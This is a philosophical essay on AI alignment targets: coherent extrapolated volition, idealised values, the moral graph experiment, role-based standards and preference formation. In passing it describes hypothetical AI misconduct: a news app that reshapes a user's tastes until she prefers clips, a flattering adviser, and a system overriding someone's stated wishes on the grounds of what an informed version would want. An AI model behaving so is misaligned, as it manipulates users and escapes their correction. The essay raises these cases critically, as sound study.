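Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed keeping informed preference as the target, but idealising it much further and applying it to the whole of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asks what people should build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to do. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters to someone who wants to help him, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want Fred's volition.

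A superintelligence would have to work out people's volitions on much harder questions, and Yudkowsky describes four changes to make in imagination:

1. They know more, as Fred does once he has looked in the boxes.
2. They think faster, so that they find the plan they would have preferred after another week's thought.
3. They are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but he really hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded as he hopes it will, the decision would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
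4. They have "grown up farther together", arguing with and influencing one another instead of reflecting alone.

The result of these changes may be hard to predict or recognise, and Yudkowsky describes it with three rough measures. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't.

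The superintelligence would act where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few strongly object. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference among 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 percent. It should also take more agreement to make the system do something than to stop it. For example, Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves would probably put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

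Where people's wishes depend on decisions they have not yet made, the system should leave their options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the system should stop visibly and safely. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of people who all want to stay alive but disagree about pizza toppings. A superintelligence should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings. But if there were no agreement in the extrapolation even about staying alive, its designers should conclude that they had defined volition badly.

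That last rule is reasonable up to a point, just as it makes sense to check a thermometer that reads 300 degrees in a bath. But it also lets designers keep redefining volition until they get the answers they expected, and then the extrapolation gives them no evidence. Arbital recognises this danger. After a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably still have flaws, and would pass only because nobody could see them.

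Giving weight to the strength of people's wishes protects minorities, but it can also hand them enormous power. In a negotiating scheme that Nick Bostrom proposed for a related problem, if the parties fail to agree, a lottery picks one of them to decide everything. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and everyone else would choose it, the lottery is worth this much to them:

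0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

They would be better off with nothing, so the 1 percent can demand nearly everything in return for not doing the worst they could. Yudkowsky credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg, and in a 2023 note he accepted it as sufficient reason not to start from such a lottery.

Yudkowsky's proposal resembles an ideal-adviser theory with all of humanity as the adviser, and Enoch's question about why we should idealise applies to it too. On the account of ethics that Arbital presents alongside the proposal, we should idealise because what is right, when a person asks about it, is constituted by what her extrapolated volition would favour. Only her volition as she is now counts, so altering people's brains until they liked murder wouldn't make murder right. Someone who thinks that moral truth doesn't depend on us might still support the proposal as a way of finding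 it. Yudkowsky says that if a moral argument would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolation would arrive at it. But a moral truth that people would go on rejecting however long they thought about it would have no influence on the machine.

### When reasonable idealisations disagree

Designers need an initial definition of knowing more or thinking better before they can start extrapolating. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, objects that different reasonable ways of idealising the same person may give different answers, with no basis for choosing between them.

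For example, suppose a woman wonders whether to devote her life to her family or to poor people abroad. We could idealise her judgement by letting her reflect alone for years with perfect information and a vivid imagination, or by having her argue for years with the best moral philosophers who ever lived. Suppose the first version of her would choose her family and the second would choose the people abroad. If we asked them which procedure was better, the first would say that the philosophers argued the second out of affections she was right to trust. The second would say that the first kept her prejudices because nobody challenged them.

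Yudkowsky wanted people's volitions to be extrapolated as they themselves would wish, but that doesn't help here, because each extrapolated version of a person approves of the procedure that produced her. He acknowledged that different starting definitions might settle into different self-consistent results, or might all converge. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggests how far apart the starting points can be by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist curious about a mathematical game.

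A defender of idealisation could say that we should act only where all reasonable procedures give the same answer. They may well all conclude that the woman shouldn't starve, which is useful, but they wouldn't help her with the decision she is facing. Somebody also has to decide which procedures are reasonable. If one included hypnosis, we would reject it based on our own view of good reasoning.

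We could instead let the woman as she is now choose the procedure, which at least gives her some authority over the result. But idealising was meant to improve on her present judgement, and she may never have thought about how she would like to be idealised.

Someone who holds the evidential reading can say that one procedure is better at detecting what is worth doing, even if we can't tell which. But we can't use the procedures themselves to find out which is better, because their results are what we disagree about.

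Carlsmith concludes that a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions, and that at some point she has to create herself by deciding. Yudkowsky comes surprisingly close to this when he says that there is probably no grand unifying theory of morality for us to discover, and that people will have to find the answer by "making the decision". This seems good advice for the woman, but it is more awkward for a developer, because a machine that acts on her idealised wishes needs some definition of them. If that definition determines whether her family or strangers take priority, the developer has decided for her.

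### Asking people which value is wiser

Nobody can run these extrapolations, but researchers can inform real people a little and ask them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll for this purpose. Organisers poll a random sample of the public, give them briefing papers, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. By then the participants know somewhat more and have, to a small extent, developed their views together.

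Suppose support for a new tax rises from 40 to 55 percent over such a weekend. The discussion has changed people's minds, but the figures don't show whether they learned something, whether the briefing papers favoured one side, or whether they wanted to agree with people they liked at their table. We have to look at why people changed their minds before we can call the second result better.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to build such reasons into the vote. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing, and not merely as a means to an end. If you are picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, whether it is open is only a practical matter, but whether you can talk intimately there reflects something you value. They asked 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, to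 do the following online, which typically took 15 minutes.

1. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to an assistant. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
2. GPT-4 interviewed her about what she would attend to in answering, and condensed her replies into a "values card" that she could edit. Someone who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" would be asked about choices of her own.
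3. GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moves from living by one participant's value to living by another's.
4. The participant read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser.

One value counts as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second in a given situation. This may be because the first clarifies what mattered about the second, or balances it with other concerns. Where most participants agreed that moving from one value to another was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow between them. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

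They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If many people think A is wiser than B, and some think D is wiser than A, D benefits from the support for A as well as from its own.

About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. About 70 percent said they had learned something about other people's values. There was also a hint that the ranking could pick out relevant experience. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, although it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Mill would have welcomed this result, since nobody had to select the competent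 judges beforehand. But the evidence covers only one value on one question, and only 22 percent of those conversations, or about 13, produced that value.

A vote on wisdom avoids part of the objection to polling experienced people about their pleasures. Participants judged for themselves which value was wiser, after reading a reason for that judgement, so nobody has to infer a judgement of value from what they liked. But this gives Socrates' argument more force. If people vote for a value because they think it wiser, their votes can't be what makes it wiser, so the graph can only be evidence. We would still need some reason to think that participants can recognise wisdom.

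The stories make that harder to establish, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each move look like a plausible gain. A skilful writer can probably make almost any change of heart look like growing up. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could sway participants and call for more work to find out how much. One good test would be to write stories for both directions, A to B and B to A, and show each to different people. If most readers of each story thought the character had become wiser, the votes would reflect how the stories were written.

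The graph contained only one small loop of values, each supposedly wiser than the one before it. This is some evidence of consistency, but a language model that consistently treated certain values as more mature would also produce stories that rarely conflicted. The researchers had not yet trained an assistant on the graph, so they couldn't say whether people would like one or be better off with it.

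### Standards for a role

Both projects try to improve on people's raw preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong place to start. They attribute four assumptions to what they call the preferentist approach:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a reward function can represent those preferences.
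2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
3. A system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. A system aligned with many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They reject the first partly because people can't always measure their values on one scale. Suppose a woman is choosing between careers in music and law, and neither seems better to her. If a reward function gives both careers the same number, an extra £100 a year for lawyers must make law the better choice, but it almost certainly wouldn't settle the matter for her. She hasn't worked out how to compare the careers, which is different from being indifferent between them, and a single number can't represent that difference.

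Against the second assumption, they argue that rationality doesn't require maximising expected utility, and that the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. The man who counts passing cars could maximise his expected utility perfectly. The third assumption doesn't make clear what an AI should do when someone's preferences change or vary with the situation. The fourth conflates different kinds of judgement, such as whether an answer is honest and whether the rater enjoyed it.

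Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each system with standards suited to its role. A good tutor, for example, doesn't write a student's essay for her, even if she would prefer that. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards, so students, parents and teachers, and perhaps employers who rely on grades, would decide the standards for a tutor. Different systems would follow different standards, and none would have to serve the combined preferences of humanity.

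This proposal clearly explains what is wrong with a flattering adviser. Advisers are supposed to help people see their situation accurately, so flattery is bad advice even if the user never tires of it. The proposal also fits how people talk about AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that survey respondents often distinguished what an assistant should do by default from what it should do on request. A choice between two answers can't record that distinction.

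But a role can have bad standards. Many employers once thought that a good servant never answered back. Agreement among everyone affected would give some protection against this, since servants would have had a say. Yet people will bring their preferences to the negotiation, and if they can't agree, somebody will have to decide. The proposal adds a requirement to give reasons that others could accept, and "I'd like it" usually isn't such a reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument.

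A year later, several of the same researchers developed the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes "thick models of value" that would record why people want things and how their values fit together. If someone puts her career before her friends, a list of her preferences looks the same whether she is ambitious or her family is pressuring her. A thick model should distinguish the two. It should also record that she values honesty *because* it allows people to trust one another, so that a system could apply the value in a situation she had never considered.

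They also argue that a theorist who wants to idealise people's preferences has to decide what counts as full information, or which conditions distort a choice. He can't settle those questions from the preferences themselves, so he must bring in a view about what matters from elsewhere. This supports the suspicion that the second step, from preference to informed preference, already contains some of the third.

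Edelman and colleagues also criticise written principles like those developers use in Constitutional AI, because a text can mix values with slogans and policies. Klingefjord and colleagues had made a similar complaint about an experiment in which members of the public voted on such principles. The resulting statements included that the AI "should be fun" and that it should "always do the right thing". Nobody could object to the second, but it gives developers no guidance on how the AI should behave.

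Thick models would restrict what can count as a value without saying which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts sentences without saying what to talk about. I doubt the restriction can be that neutral. Edelman and colleagues want to separate love and responsibility from fads and addictions by asking what most people would recognise as legitimate values. Those people would be another panel of judges, deciding which of a person's desires deserve to count. Edelman and colleagues also say that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Gabriel, Zhi-Xuan and the inventors of the moral graph all signed the paper, so it is a useful statement of their shared position, but their agreement is not independent evidence that the position is true.

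### Preferences that form in conversation

All these methods assume that people already have values for a system to learn. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue from research in psychology and economics that people partly form their preferences while expressing them. People favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes the chance of surviving than when she describes the equivalent chance of dying. After a difficult choice, they often value the option they chose more than they did before. Asking someone what she wants therefore influences her preferences, and an assistant that talks to her every day influences them constantly.

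This is a problem for the moral graph, because GPT-4's interview may have helped to create the values it recorded. Participants said they came away with a better idea of what mattered to them. The interview may have uncovered values they already held, or given them a neat formulation which they then adopted.

A system's ability to change preferences is also a problem for anyone who wants to judge the system by how well it satisfies them. Suppose a woman likes long articles, and two news apps each aim to please her. The first finds her good articles. The second shows her short clips until she prefers clips, and then finds her good clips. After a year on either app, she is satisfied with nine out of ten items. If we look only at satisfied preferences, the two apps have done equally well.

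Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should pay attention to how a system changes what people want. Among other things, they want those changes to be free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. But the woman with the second app may sincerely endorse her new taste for clips, even though her earlier self would have been dismayed. Choosing which of her reflections to trust is Carlsmith's problem again, made harder because the app helped to produce one of them.

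### The case for asking people what they want

Defenders of preferences can reply that every alternative puts someone else in charge. In Yudkowsky's proposal, programmers write the first definition of volition. For the moral graph, researchers chose the questions and a language model wrote the stories. Someone has to invite the people who negotiate a tutor's standards. Arbital puts the complaint bluntly, saying that whoever combines people's wishes is really "deciding what the AI will do". It replies that some ways of deciding are still much less selfish than others, and that extrapolating everyone's wishes is about as unselfish a choice as a designer can make.

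Preferences aren't a neutral target either, since a company that uses RLHF chooses the raters and how much their answers count. The advantage of preferences is that people can tell when someone has got theirs wrong. If an assistant books a woman a seaside holiday and she wanted mountains, she can say so. But if it books the seaside on the grounds that a fully informed version of her would have wanted it, she can't check that claim, and her objection can be dismissed as a sign that she isn't fully informed.

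Yudkowsky takes this danger seriously where humans are concerned. He says that a friend shouldn't extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because we are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to a superintelligence. He thinks a genie that explained to Fred why his wish would kill him, and then granted it because he insisted, would have done something close to murder. That may be right about a genie that can predict what Fred would come to think, but current assistants are much more like the friend.

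Unlike a theorist with an imaginary adviser, an assistant can also inform the actual person. If it knows about the hospital, it can tell the man who wants to write to his brother. He may then drop the letter, and his informed preference will be a fact about him instead of a guess. This won't work for knowledge that takes ten years at sea to acquire, and the assistant can influence him by how it tells him. But he can question what it says or ring his brother. If he still wants to send the letter, the friend's rule suggests that the assistant should help him write it, unless he wants to include a threat, because then his brother's interests count too.
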